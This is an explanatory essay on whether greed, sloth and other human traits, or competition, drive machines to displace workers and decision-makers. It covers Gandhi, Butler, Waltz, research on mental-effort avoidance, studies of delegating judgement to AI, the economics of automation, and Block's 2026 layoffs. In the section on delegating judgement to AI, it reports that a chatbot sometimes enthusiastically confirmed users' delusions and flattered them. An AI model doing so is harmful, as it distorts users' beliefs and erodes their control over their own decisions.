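# Is human nature the root cause of machines displacing people?

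## The claim and how it can be tested

Since at least the nineteenth century, critics of machinery have argued that lasting features of human nature, such as greed, sloth, the drive to be productive and the wish for power, ultimately cause other people to lose work, and sometimes control, to machines. On this view, the power loom, the industrial robot and artificial intelligence are successive ways of pursuing the same ends. The main rival explanation is that competition produces the same outcome whatever people are like. The two explanations call for different remedies, because better character would help if human nature is the cause but might achieve nothing if competition is.

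### Gandhi and Butler

Mohandas Gandhi, the leader of India's independence movement, made the claim in an interview that his weekly *Young India* printed on 13 November 1924. *Dialogue Between G. Ramachandran and Gandhiji on Technology* reproduces the text. A student, G. Ramachandran, asked Gandhi whether he was against all machinery. Gandhi replied that he could hardly be, since the human body is a machine and so is a toothpick. He objected to a "craze" for labour-saving machinery, which people carry on until thousands have no work and starve in the streets. He said, in a sentence also included in the anthology *The place of machinery*, "The impetus behind it all is not the philanthropy to save labour, but greed."

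Gandhi allowed exceptions and discussed one at length, the Singer sewing machine. He said Singer saw his wife labouring over her seams and devised the machine out of love for her, which also spared that labour for everyone else who could afford one. Ramachandran pointed out that sewing machines are made in factories full of ordinary power-driven machinery. Gandhi agreed, and proposed that the state own or control those factories and run them for the benefit of humanity instead of for profit, with a living wage and work that was more than drudgery. He ended by saying, "replace greed by love and everything will come right."

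According to that last sentence, a change of motive is enough. If so, the state-controlled factory, which is a change of ownership, would be unnecessary. Gandhi may have meant public ownership as a way to change people's motives, but he did not explain how it would do so. He also gave no evidence for the Singer story, and even if it is accurate, it concerns only the inventor. A clothing manufacturer who buys the machine to dismiss hand-sewers gets the same device as a husband who buys it for his wife. Employment depends on who buys the machine and on what terms, whatever the inventor's motive.

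Gandhi did not always blame the greed of owners, either. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), he asked how anyone could blame Manchester for ruining Indian handicraft when Indians had worn Manchester cloth. *Gandhi on machinery (1919–47)*, a selection from his collected works, contains a third explanation, which does not depend on anyone's motives. It comes from a report of his address to industries ministers at Poona in 1946, where he defined a machine as an appliance that tends to displace human or animal labour instead of supplementing it. He said one machine did the work of a hundred people or more and left them unemployed, "not because it was desirable but because that was its law".

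The English novelist Samuel Butler, in *Erewhon* (1872), described a country that had destroyed its machines. He first tried out the idea in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. In the novel, a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" sets off a civil war that reportedly halves the population, and the winning side wrecks all the more complicated machines. The book is a satire and the treatise has a fictional author, so its opinions may not be Butler's. In the chapter of *Erewhon* that opens the treatise, this author says he fears no existing machine but is alarmed by how fast machines improve. Other people reply that a machine is a servant, which its owners scrap once it stops being useful. He answers that the servant becomes the master by imperceptible steps, and that people who lost every machine and all mechanical knowledge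 at once would die out in six weeks.

He gives two reasons why people got into this position. The first is that machines have preyed on man's "grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". The second is that a man who fails to do his best to advance machinery is "left behind in the race of competition", which means discomfort and perhaps death. Taken literally, these are claims about what people prefer and what happens to those who abstain, although the wording describes machines as schemers.

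Greed and competition could each explain why an owner buys machines. Suppose a mill owner loses all interest in wealth. If greed was the cause, he stops buying machines and his weavers keep their work. If the cause was the threat from rival mills, he must keep buying machines or lose his customers, and his weavers lose their work whichever happens. Gandhi's remedy therefore works for this owner only if greed was the cause. Butler's Erewhonians end mechanisation by force across the whole country at once, so nobody who gives up machines faces a domestic rival who keeps them.

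### Displacement, delegation and incentives

Machines can displace people from work or from control. *Displacement from work* means that people lose paid tasks to machines, as Gandhi's starving thousands did. *Displacement from control* means that people lose decisions to machines, as Butler's Erewhonians did. Either can happen without the other. A hand-weaver may lose his trade to a power loom while people still decide what the loom weaves, and a loan officer may keep her salary but approve whatever score the computer returns. Gandhi also worried about control. According to *Gandhi on machinery (1919–47)*, he warned in 1931 that machines would engulf civilisation if people let machines control them.

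*Delegation* means handing a task or decision to a machine, whether or not anyone loses a job as a result. In the 1924 interview, Gandhi said he would welcome a machine for straightening crooked spindles, provided that every spinner had one of her own, and he expected the blacksmiths to go on making the spindles. The spinner would delegate a chore and, if Gandhi was right about the blacksmiths, no trade would disappear. An explanation of displacement therefore has to cover both why people delegate and why saving effort leads to somebody losing income or a say in decisions.

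A *trait* is a lasting disposition of people. An *incentive* is the gain or loss that a situation attaches to a choice, whoever makes it. An observer can easily confuse the two. An owner who dismisses twenty workers to save their wages looks greedy, but a generous owner with the same debts might do the same. An *institution* is a law, contract, custom or organisation that sets incentives for many people at once. A statute on redundancy pay is one example, and Gandhi's nationalised factory would have been another.

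### What "human nature" must mean

The claim that human nature causes displacement is informative only if "human nature" means traits that are widespread, stable and not solely the product of teaching. If the term covers everything people do, human nature causes displacement only in the trivial sense that it causes every other human activity. The traits must be widespread because, if only mill owners were greedy, the explanation would be about mill owners, or about how people come to own mills, and different owners would solve the problem. They must be stable because a disposition that comes and goes within a decade cannot account for two centuries of mechanisation. They must be more than taught because, if schools and employers instil the drive to be productive, the explanation has to begin with schools and employers. Traits can vary in strength from person to person, as height does, and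 still be common to the species.

The trait must also rule out some outcomes. Kenneth Waltz (1959), in *Man, the State, and War*, complained that human nature is complex enough to justify any hypothesis. If greed is used to explain both why one owner buys looms and why his neighbour keeps low-paid hand-weavers, it explains neither decision. Something else, probably the level of wages, accounts for the difference.

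Gandhi's view fits poorly with the requirement of stability, because he thought love could replace greed. Waltz found the same split among writers on war. Some thought war was inevitable because people are irredeemably bad, while others thought wars could end because people can change. He grouped them together because both look for the cause of war inside the individual.

### Three levels of explanation

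Waltz, an American scholar of international relations, asked where the major causes of war lie. He sorted the answers of philosophers and statesmen into three groups, which he called images: causes within people, within the structure of separate states, and within the system of states.

At the level of people, one explanation is that wars come from selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. At the level of states, the explanation is that bad states make wars and good ones would live at peace with one another. The English liberal Richard Cobden took that view in a speech at Leeds in 1849, saying that self-governing peoples such as the English were not disposed to war. A few years later England fought Russia without having been attacked, and in 1857 Cobden lost his seat in Parliament because he had opposed the war. At the level of the system, the explanation is that a state that wants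 peace may still have to consider attacking first, because no authority protects it from a rival that might attack later, when it has the advantage. Waltz traced this argument to Rousseau, among others.

The scheme carries over to machines with little alteration.

| Level | Cause of war | Cause of displacement | Remedy that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Selfishness, aggression, stupidity | Greed, sloth, the drives for productivity and power | A change in what people want |
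| Single organisation | The constitution of a state | The ownership and management of a firm, office or army | A change of ownership or of internal rules |
| System | No authority above states | Rivals who gain customers, capital or territory from whoever automates less | A rule that binds all the rivals |

The comparison between firms and states is imperfect because rival states have no government over them, while rival firms in one country have a parliament that can bind them all at once. A cause at the level of the system may therefore be easier to remove for firms than for states.

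Waltz argued that every remedy assumes a cause, so a remedy aimed at the wrong level can fail even if people carry it out faithfully. He added that if human nature is only one of several causes of war, even people who think it cannot change can keep looking for the conditions of peace.

### Four tests

*The test of change* is whether the outcome would be different if the trait were different. For example, one imagines weaker greed while wages, laws, rivals and the price of machines stay the same. The result depends heavily on whose greed weakens. In Butler's account, someone who abstains alone falls behind, but if everybody abstained, nobody would fall behind. A trait can therefore pass the test for a whole population but fail it for any single member, and appeals to the conscience of individual owners depend on the trait passing for a single member.

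*The test of variation* is whether a constant trait can explain why displacement varies between places and times. One of Waltz's objections to explaining war by human nature was that the explanation fails this test. E-International Relations' *Is War Primarily the Product of ‘Human Nature’?* repeats the objection in words from a 1995 book by Griffiths: "one cannot explain both war and peace by arguing that man is wicked". By the same reasoning, if people were as greedy in 1750 as in 1850, greed alone cannot explain why there were so many more power looms in 1850.

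Someone who blames greed can explain in two ways why machines displaced people at some times and places and not others. She can say that greed is constant but works together with something that varies, such as the price of a loom. That is plausible, but then the price explains when and where people lost work, and greed explains at most why anyone responded to the price. Or she can say that greed itself varies in strength. She then needs to measure greed independently of the number of machines, and the more her measure varies between countries and centuries, the less it looks like a measure of human nature.

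*The test of motive* is whether people with different motives produce the same outcome in the same situation. If a greedy owner, a devout one and a salaried public manager all mechanise at about the same rate when they face the same costs and rivals, greed does not explain what they did. If a weavers' co-operative keeps workers whom a joint-stock company dismisses, motive may explain the difference, but so may ownership.

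People's statements about their own motives are weak evidence here. Chris Brown (2009), in *Structural Realism, Classical Realism and Human Nature*, gives an ancient example from Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. Athenian envoys plead that necessity forced them to expand their empire, and that the Spartans would have done the same in their place. In the same speech they also attribute their conduct to ordinary human behaviour, and later Athenian speakers talk of an innate compulsion to rule. A reader can therefore cite Thucydides equally easily as evidence that the system caused the expansion or that human nature did.

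*The test of depth* is whether a further cause lies behind the trait. Waltz reads Rousseau as saying that human nature is largely a product of the society people live in, so a bad polity makes people bad. If a system of trade enriches the greedy and bankrupts everybody else, the system may cause its merchants' greed, which then affects their workers. The test needs a limit, because every trait has some earlier cause, if only natural selection, and nobody can now change the evolutionary past. An earlier cause replaces the trait in the explanation only if changing that cause would also change the trait, and with it the outcome.

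### Necessary conditions and root causes

A *necessary condition* is something without which the outcome could not have happened. A *root cause* is a cause that does not merely pass on the effect of a deeper one, and that could be changed in a way that would change the outcome. Oxygen is a necessary condition of a house fire, but every house in the street has oxygen and only one burned down, so the investigator looks at the wiring. A faulty wire is a root cause unless it was only the result of the landlord's standing refusal to pay for repairs. Oxygen is not a root cause because, although removing it would have prevented the fire, nobody can remove it from a house where people live.

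The distinction matters for competition as much as for greed. Theorists of collective action often cite Rousseau's parable of the hunt, in which a group can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post. When a hare runs past one man, he chases it and the others lose the deer. The usual moral is that the situation forces him to leave. Brown replies that the outcome depends on Rousseau's assumptions about people, because the hunter leaves only if he is unscrupulous and cares little for his companions.

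Brown's objection is partly right. Rewards and penalties move only people who care about them, and the threat of bankruptcy leads to mechanisation only because owners mind going bankrupt. But minding bankruptcy is a much more basic disposition than greed. An owner who only wants to keep paying his weavers minds it too. Every explanation of displacement needs some basic disposition of this kind, just as every fire needs oxygen. For greed, sloth or the love of power to be a root cause, more of the trait would have to lead to more displacement while wages, machine prices and rivals stayed the same.

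## Sloth: saving effort by handing over tasks and judgement

Sloth is more obviously linked to machines than the other traits are, because people usually want machines in order to save effort. Sloth here means a lasting tendency to avoid physical or mental effort, and implies no blame. If it is a root cause of displacement, it must lead people to delegate a task to a machine, then to depend on the machine, and finally to lose the task or the decision.

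### From convenience to dependence

The loan officer who approves whatever score the computer returns once spent a tiring hour on each application, reading accounts and payslips. The computer produced a score in a second, and at first she used it to check her own judgement. After some months she looked at the score first and opened the accounts only when it surprised her. With less practice she read accounts more slowly and missed more, so a check took more effort and caught fewer mistakes. Eventually she would have needed longer to decide an application unaided than before the computer arrived. If her younger colleagues never learned to do it, the bank could take the task back only by training people from scratch.

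Each step makes the next more likely, but the process can stop at any of them. She may enjoy reading accounts, the bank may require written reasons for every decision, or the computer may make such obvious mistakes that she keeps checking.

A diligent officer might also check less over time. Suppose the score is wrong for one application in fifty and an hour's reading always reveals the error. She then needs fifty hours, on average, to find each error. If the supplier improves the program until it errs once in five hundred applications, she needs five hundred hours, and a sensible bank might give her other work. Laziness affects how early she stops checking, and so does who is harmed by mistakes. When the score wrongly rejects a sound applicant, the applicant loses the house but the officer is unaffected, so even a mild dislike of reading accounts may be enough to make her stop.

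### How strongly people avoid mental effort

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", by which an animal learns to take the easier of two routes to the same reward. Psychologists and economists long assumed that the law also applied to thinking, although nearly all the evidence concerned physical effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues tested this assumption directly in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010).

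In their first experiment, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a digit, and its colour told the participant to judge either whether the digit was below five or whether it was even. In the easier deck, the colour matched the previous card's nine times in ten, so the participant could usually keep answering the same question. In the harder deck, it matched only one time in ten. Nobody told the participants about this difference. On average they chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

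Kool and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so nobody could expect to leave sooner by choosing the easier deck. Fourteen participants made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck yet chose it 80% of the time, so they were not simply avoiding mistakes. Twelve people who said they had noticed no difference between the decks still chose the easier one 71% of the time. In a later experiment with subtraction problems, 16 people chose the problems without carrying 73% of the time. Nine of them showed no significant preference, but nobody significantly preferred the harder problems.

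*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar result from a much larger test with the same kind of task, in which 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Participants with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, so the preference is not a sign of low ability.

These preferences are common but moderate. People still chose the harder deck about a third of the time, even though it offered no extra reward. Kool and colleagues also found that avoidance responded to incentives. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, participants were largely indifferent when two options differed only slightly in difficulty, and some favoured the harder one. People will therefore accept more effort if they get enough in return.

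### Whether effort feels bad

People's choices do not show how effort feels, so *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) used responses to the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people complete straight after a task. One item asks how hard they had to work to achieve their level of performance, and another asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. The paper combined 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including surgeons, fighter pilots and students.

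On a scale of 0 to 100, each additional point of effort went with 0.85 points more negative feeling. Of the 15 features of the people and tasks that the researchers examined, including education, work experience and control over the task, only region made a significant difference. The association was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America, though still clear. This is good evidence that the trait is widespread, at least for tasks that researchers set. Negative feeling averaged only 34.6 out of 100, so the finding does not mean that thinking makes people miserable. David and colleagues also acknowledge that their data are observational, so some property of the tasks could have raised both scores.

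Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone thinks. Difficulty can annoy people for reasons other than the thinking itself, such as repeated failure. They add that it is unclear whether people had chosen to take up any of the tasks themselves. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* supports this second doubt. Its participants tended to feel negative about effort a task required and positive about effort they chose to give.

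People tend to avoid effort, yet some of them sometimes enjoy it, a puzzle that Inzlicht and colleagues named the "effort paradox" in 2018. David and colleagues recognise the puzzle and argue that people play chess for its rewards, despite the effort. They also describe a 1979 experiment in which rats that had to run an alley five times for food later worked harder at pressing a lever than rats that had to run it only once. This is slight evidence, because each group had only five rats, and it concerns behaviour rather than feelings, but it suggests that training can change how readily an animal exerts itself.

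Computers have long played better chess than any human, but people still play their own games, whether they enjoy the effort or only put up with it, because a player who hands over the moves is no longer playing. Sloth should therefore lead people to delegate mainly when they want a result and do not care about producing it themselves, as in much paid work. Bijleveld, in Radboud University's *Thinking hard ‘hurts’*, expects generative AI to spare people a good deal of unpleasant brainwork, but also to make the results of their work less rewarding. If he is right, people may choose the easier way each time and end up less satisfied with their work.

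### Handing judgement to AI

Most machines take over a procedure, but a chatbot can also take over the judgement about what to think or do. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose adding a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's head. They predict "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny and override both their intuition and their deliberation.

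They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. Its best-known question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, they argue that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That is a large claim to base on puzzles with one right answer, which are quite different from decisions about a mortgage or a marriage.

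Sloth also explains only part of what they call surrender. It can explain why someone skips deliberation, which is tiring, but it cannot easily explain why someone drops an intuition, because intuition takes hardly any effort. A person who thinks "ten cents" and then accepts a different answer from the AI probably believes that the AI is more likely to be right. Such trust varies. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm, and others in which people rejected automation after seeing it make errors.

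Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that there is too little evidence to tell how often people surrender important decisions to AI, because most studies record people's intentions or their own reports of using it. They count a decision as surrendered only if someone bases it on an AI's output with little checking, comparison or thought.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined behaviour more directly by using a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs and ones in which users left moral judgements, or value-laden decisions and actions, to the AI. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's wording unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying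 things like "it wasn't me".

The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe cases of handing over personal decisions were rarer still. The figures do not show how far sloth leads to dependence, because Sharma and colleagues rated single conversations, mostly for the potential for harm, and could not track a person's skill over months. They also left out much delegation that would matter at work, such as having the AI write a routine report, because it does not involve handing over a value-laden decision.

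Their data on users' ratings are more direct evidence of motive. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could reflect a robust human desire to defer. It could equally reflect flattery, since in some of the worst conversations the AI enthusiastically confirmed a user's delusions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the mix of users who leave feedback may have changed.

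### Why people keep using it

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore believed that AI help with her emails and meetings had brought her higher pay and respect from male colleagues. A German flight attendant used AI to learn to make music and become a DJ.

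These people delegated in order to do more, which is nearly the opposite of sloth. One participant who does fit the pattern of sloth is Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore and used the time she saved to take two-hour lunches with colleagues. But an ambitious employee and a lazy one may hand the same email to the same chatbot, so an observer can infer little about employees' motives from how much they delegate.

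These users kept using chatbots despite errors. An American business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot. She may have continued out of habit, or because she reasonably judged that the benefits outweighed one failure. Beacock and colleagues also recruited only daily users, so their sample left out anyone who had tried a chatbot and given up. The gains are the users' own impressions, and several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI products.

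Some participants feared that they were losing skills. An American called Travis caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself that he was "getting dumb". His fear is consistent with the step in which skill declines, but it doesn't show that his arithmetic got worse. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that there is almost no systematic study of how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to deliberate for themselves.

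People can lose a skill without losing control. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, according to Sharma and colleagues. But the loan officer needs her skill to notice when the score is wrong. Even so, her employer may matter more than her character. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that a human supervisor can contest a machine's output only with enough time, information, incentive and attention. If the bank allows her four minutes for each application, she will approve the score whether she is lazy or conscientious.

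### The translator's four hours

The link between sloth and lost jobs is weaker. For example, an agency employs ten translators, who each finish one translation in an eight-hour day. Software then cuts the time per translation to four hours. The number of translators the agency needs is the number of translations per day, multiplied by the hours each translation takes and divided by the hours each person works per day. The effect on employment therefore also depends on how many translations the agency has to do and how long each person works.

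| Use of the saving | Jobs per day | Hours per job | Hours per translator | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the software) | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Leisure | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| More output | 20 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Fewer staff | 10 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Mixed outcomes are also possible. If lower prices bring in 14 jobs a day, the agency needs seven translators. Customers determine the number of jobs, while contracts and law largely determine the hours. The employer decides whether to keep more people than the work requires, based on wages and profit. The calculation doesn't include how much the translators dislike effort.

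Suppose all ten are lazy and want to go home at lunchtime. They get their wish only if the agency pays them the same for half the hours. If it pays by the hour and sends them home early, they keep their jobs but lose half their income. If it doubles their workload, they work as long as before. If it dismisses five of them, those five gain free time but lose their income from the agency. Now suppose all ten love hard work and would rather translate every sentence by hand. The agency can still require them to use the software, and it can still cut their paid hours, double their workload or dismiss five of them.

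A self-employed translator has more say. If her clients keep paying €400 for a job that now takes her four hours, she can take the afternoon off. If they learn how long the work now takes and offer €200, she must do two jobs a day to earn what she did before. Her wish for ease is again the same in both cases, but whether she can satisfy it depends on the price.

A translator can also lose work through her customers' sloth. A client who pastes a letter into a free program avoids having to find a translator, explain the job and wait. The client also avoids the fee, so it is hard to tell whether the ease or the price decided it. Some clients would probably use the program even if it cost as much as a translator, because it is quicker, and in those cases the wish for ease does take away paid work. How much work translators lose this way would depend on how many clients value speed and convenience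 above a better text.

Sloth has a stronger effect on who controls the translation. The software drafts every sentence and the translator decides whether to change it. With the same software, deadline and fee, a lazier translator will accept more sentences without comparing them with the original, so the software will determine more of the final wording. By the test of change, sloth is therefore a cause of individuals' gradual loss of control, although trust in the machine and lack of time can produce the same result. Whether a whole society loses control also depends on rivalry between AI developers and between states. Sloth helps to explain why people want labour-saving machines, but it does not explain why five translators lose their jobs instead of all ten getting a free afternoon.

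## Greed: the decision to replace a worker for profit

If the translation agency dismissed five of its ten translators to save their wages, Gandhi would probably have called the motive greed. *Greed* here means wanting more without limit and at other people's expense, which ordinary cost-saving need not involve. An owner who automates only until she has repaid a loan has a limit, and one who first finds her translators equally good jobs elsewhere does not profit at their expense. Greed is easiest to recognise when someone who already has plenty keeps cutting, or imposes a large loss on a worker for a tiny saving.

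### Whose greed

Suppose a publicly traded company owns the agency. The manager who signs the dismissal letters gets a bonus if profits rise, but most of the profit goes to shareholders, including pension funds that invest the savings of nurses and bus drivers. A nurse saving for retirement wants only enough to live on, and she never hears about the dismissed translators. A customer who leaves for a rival that charges 10% less pushes the agency to cut costs much as a shareholder who demands more profit does.

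The translators can therefore lose their jobs even though nobody involved is greedy. The manager knows them by name but receives little of the saving. The nurse and the customers share it without knowing anything about the translators. An appeal to conscience is likely to reach only the manager, who may lose her own job if she refuses to make the cuts.

### The replacement rule

Whoever makes the decision, a simple rule describes it. The decider replaces the worker on a task when

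*wage cost per unit − machine cost per unit > value of keeping the worker, per unit*

The value of keeping the worker is the profit per unit the decider would give up to avoid dismissing them. It is zero for someone who cares only about profit.

For example, a worker earns $60,000 a year and makes 20,000 units, so labour costs $3.00 a unit. A machine can make the same unit for $2.70, and that cost falls by 20% a year. A manager who cares only about profit replaces the worker immediately to save 30 cents a unit. A kinder manager would give up $1.00 a unit, or $20,000 a year, to keep him, so she replaces him only when the machine's cost falls below $2.00 a unit, which takes about 16 months.

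The wait is ln(2.70 ÷ 2.00) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.34 years. The same calculation gives the wait for other managers.

| Value of keeping the worker, per unit | Replaces him when the machine costs less than | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.00 | None |
| $0.50 | $2.50 | 4 months |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 16 months |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | 4 years 5 months |
| $2.50 | $0.50 | 7 years 7 months |
| $3.00 | $0 | Never replaces him |

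As long as the machine's cost keeps falling towards zero, a manager's kindness delays the worker's dismissal but doesn't prevent it, unless the manager would give up the whole $3.00. Keeping the worker means forgoing more money each year. After ten years, the machine costs 29 cents a unit and the manager forgoes about $54,000 a year.

The delay still helps the worker, who earns about $80,000 in those 16 months and has time to retrain or look for another job. The effect of kindness also grows, since the first dollar delays the dismissal by 16 months and the second by another three years.

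Many kind managers might achieve much more than one. If every manager thought keeping the worker was worth $1.00 a unit, nobody would buy the machine at $2.70. Its maker would then have no revenue to pay for improvements, and might never get the cost down to $2.00. A single manager has to take the 20% annual fall in cost as given, but it depends partly on how many other managers are willing to buy early.

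### When kindness can last

Machines need energy, repairs and supervision, so their costs may level off. If this machine never costs less than $2.20 a unit, it never saves more than 80 cents a unit. The manager who would give up $1.00 keeps the worker permanently, while one who would give up only 50 cents replaces him after four months. In this case the manager's character determines whether the worker loses his job, as well as when.

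Customers may also pay extra for human work, as people do for live music. If they pay $1.50 more for each unit that a person makes, a manager loses that income by switching to the machine. Even a manager who cares only about profit then waits until the machine costs less than $1.50 a unit, which takes about two years and eight months. Her worker keeps his job twice as long as the worker of the kind manager, whose customers don't care who makes the product. A wage cut delays the switch much less. If the worker accepts $2.60 a unit instead of $3.00, the machine becomes cheaper after two months.

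### Well-paid tasks and so-so automation

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) assume that firms place no value on keeping a worker. In their model, a firm automates a task if a machine can produce the same output for no more than the worker costs. They add that some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, for example because of union contracts, licensing rules, bargaining or social norms. Economists call this excess a *rent*. If two tasks are equally easy to automate and one pays a rent, the firm saves more by automating that one.

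Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the jobs Americans lost to automation between 1980 and 2016 paid, on average, about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. If that holds for the worker on $60,000, his next best job pays about $44,400. A manager who buys the machine at $2.70 a unit saves the firm $6,000 a year and costs the worker about $15,600. Together, the firm and the worker are $9,600 a year worse off, although only the saving appears in the firm's accounts. This assumes that he finds the other job at once, as workers do in the model. His loss is larger if he spends months unemployed.

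A manager who gave the worker's loss the same weight as the firm's gain would wait about ten months, until the machine cost less than $2.22. The kinder manager replaces him after 16 months, when the machine saves $20,000 a year. The firm could pay him the full $15,600 each year and still gain. If it keeps the whole saving instead, it gains at his expense when it could have gained without harming him, which makes the charge of greed more plausible.

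Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that savings from automation raised US productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain by pushing people into work where they contributed less. They also estimate that automation accounts for about half of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers. These figures come from a working paper and depend on how well they measured rents, which nobody can observe directly. They tried several indicators, including how much people's wages fell after they lost a job and how rarely people quit, and found the same shift away from well-paid jobs with each.

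Firms in the model automate well-paid tasks to minimise costs. This is poor evidence of greed, because a charity that minimised costs would automate the same tasks. But minimising costs gives no weight to the worker's loss, and ignoring that loss is part of what people mean when they call a firm greedy.

Acemoglu and Restrepo are also known for the idea of "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity very little. At $2.70 a unit, the machine is so-so because it cuts the cost by only 10%. At 30 cents, it would cut the cost by 90%. The worker loses the task either way, but only a large fall in cost can lower prices enough to bring in new orders, which create other jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021) explains how large changes in wage inequality can accompany modest gains in productivity.

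Kindness is most useful against so-so automation, meaning machines that save little money. A manager who would give up $1.00 of profit per unit to keep a worker rejects a machine that saves 30 cents but buys one that saves more than a dollar. She therefore protects the jobs whose loss would benefit customers and shareholders least. A manager who gives workers' losses no weight buys any machine that is even slightly cheaper than a person.

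### Whether the manager's outlook matters

If competition left managers no choice, their values would make no difference to their workers. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) tested this by following firms in the United States and Denmark after a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without. Within five years, pay was 6% lower in the American firms and 3% lower in the Danish ones, relative to firms without business graduates in charge. The workers' share of the firm's income fell by five percentage points in the American firms and three in the Danish ones.

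Struggling firms might appoint business graduates to cut costs, which would produce the same pattern. But wages and output at the firms that appointed them had not been trending differently beforehand. Acemoglu and colleagues also found similar results when they looked only at firms whose previous chief executive had retired or, in the Danish data, died.

They then examined what Danish firms did when demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. A 10% increase in value added per worker raised wages by 1.7% under chief executives without a business degree, but under those with one, wages did not rise and the firm kept the gains. When exports fell, both kinds of manager treated wages alike, perhaps because cutting pay is hard even for managers determined to reduce costs.

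Profits rose at firms run by business graduates, mainly because the firms paid workers less. In the United States, their shareholders also earned returns about 5% higher. The firms did not produce, invest or sell noticeably more. Managers without business degrees had shared profits with workers without any visible harm to output, so they had some room to be generous despite competition.

These results concern wages, and employment did not change, so they do not show that business graduates replace more people with machines. They do make it plausible that a manager's outlook affects how much she values keeping a worker, and they count against human nature as the source of that outlook. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) argued that people acquired these values and practices through business education, and that the courses did not simply attract people who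 were unwilling to share. To separate these explanations, they used role models who had influenced Danish students' choice of degree. The 2025 version points to business schools' teaching that a company exists to increase its shareholders' profits and that good managers remove unnecessary costs. If those lessons affected wages, different lessons might have led to higher pay.

### Block's layoffs: cause or excuse

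On 26 February 2026 Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, co-founder and chief executive Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could do more and do it better. The company was already growing, with gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 up 24% on a year earlier, and it expected adjusted operating income to grow by 54% in 2026.

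Critics accused Dorsey of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for ordinary cuts. Block had more than tripled its staff, from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and its share price had fallen 40% since early 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* (Small, 2026). Futurism reported that Dan Dolev, an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho, said most of the cuts were probably not due to AI. The company had already gone through three rounds of layoffs since 2024. Gizmodo noted that Dorsey had attributed the most recent one, which began that same month, to poor performance.

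In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, defended the AI explanation. She said gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and $1 million in 2025, and would be about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. The 2026 figure is weak evidence, because dismissing nearly half the staff almost doubles gross profit per employee whatever the reason. The same gross profit divided among the old workforce of 10,000 would be about $1.2 million each. The rise before 2026 is more informative, but part of it came from lending, which can grow without many more employees.

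Ahuja also said that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September, and that staff had built a risk model in a fraction of the three months it used to take. If those figures are right, Block needed fewer engineers for the same work. But many of the people it dismissed may not have been engineers, and current and former employees told reporters that AI could not replace them, according to HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off*. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term, so at least at first, some tasks passed to colleagues rather than machines.

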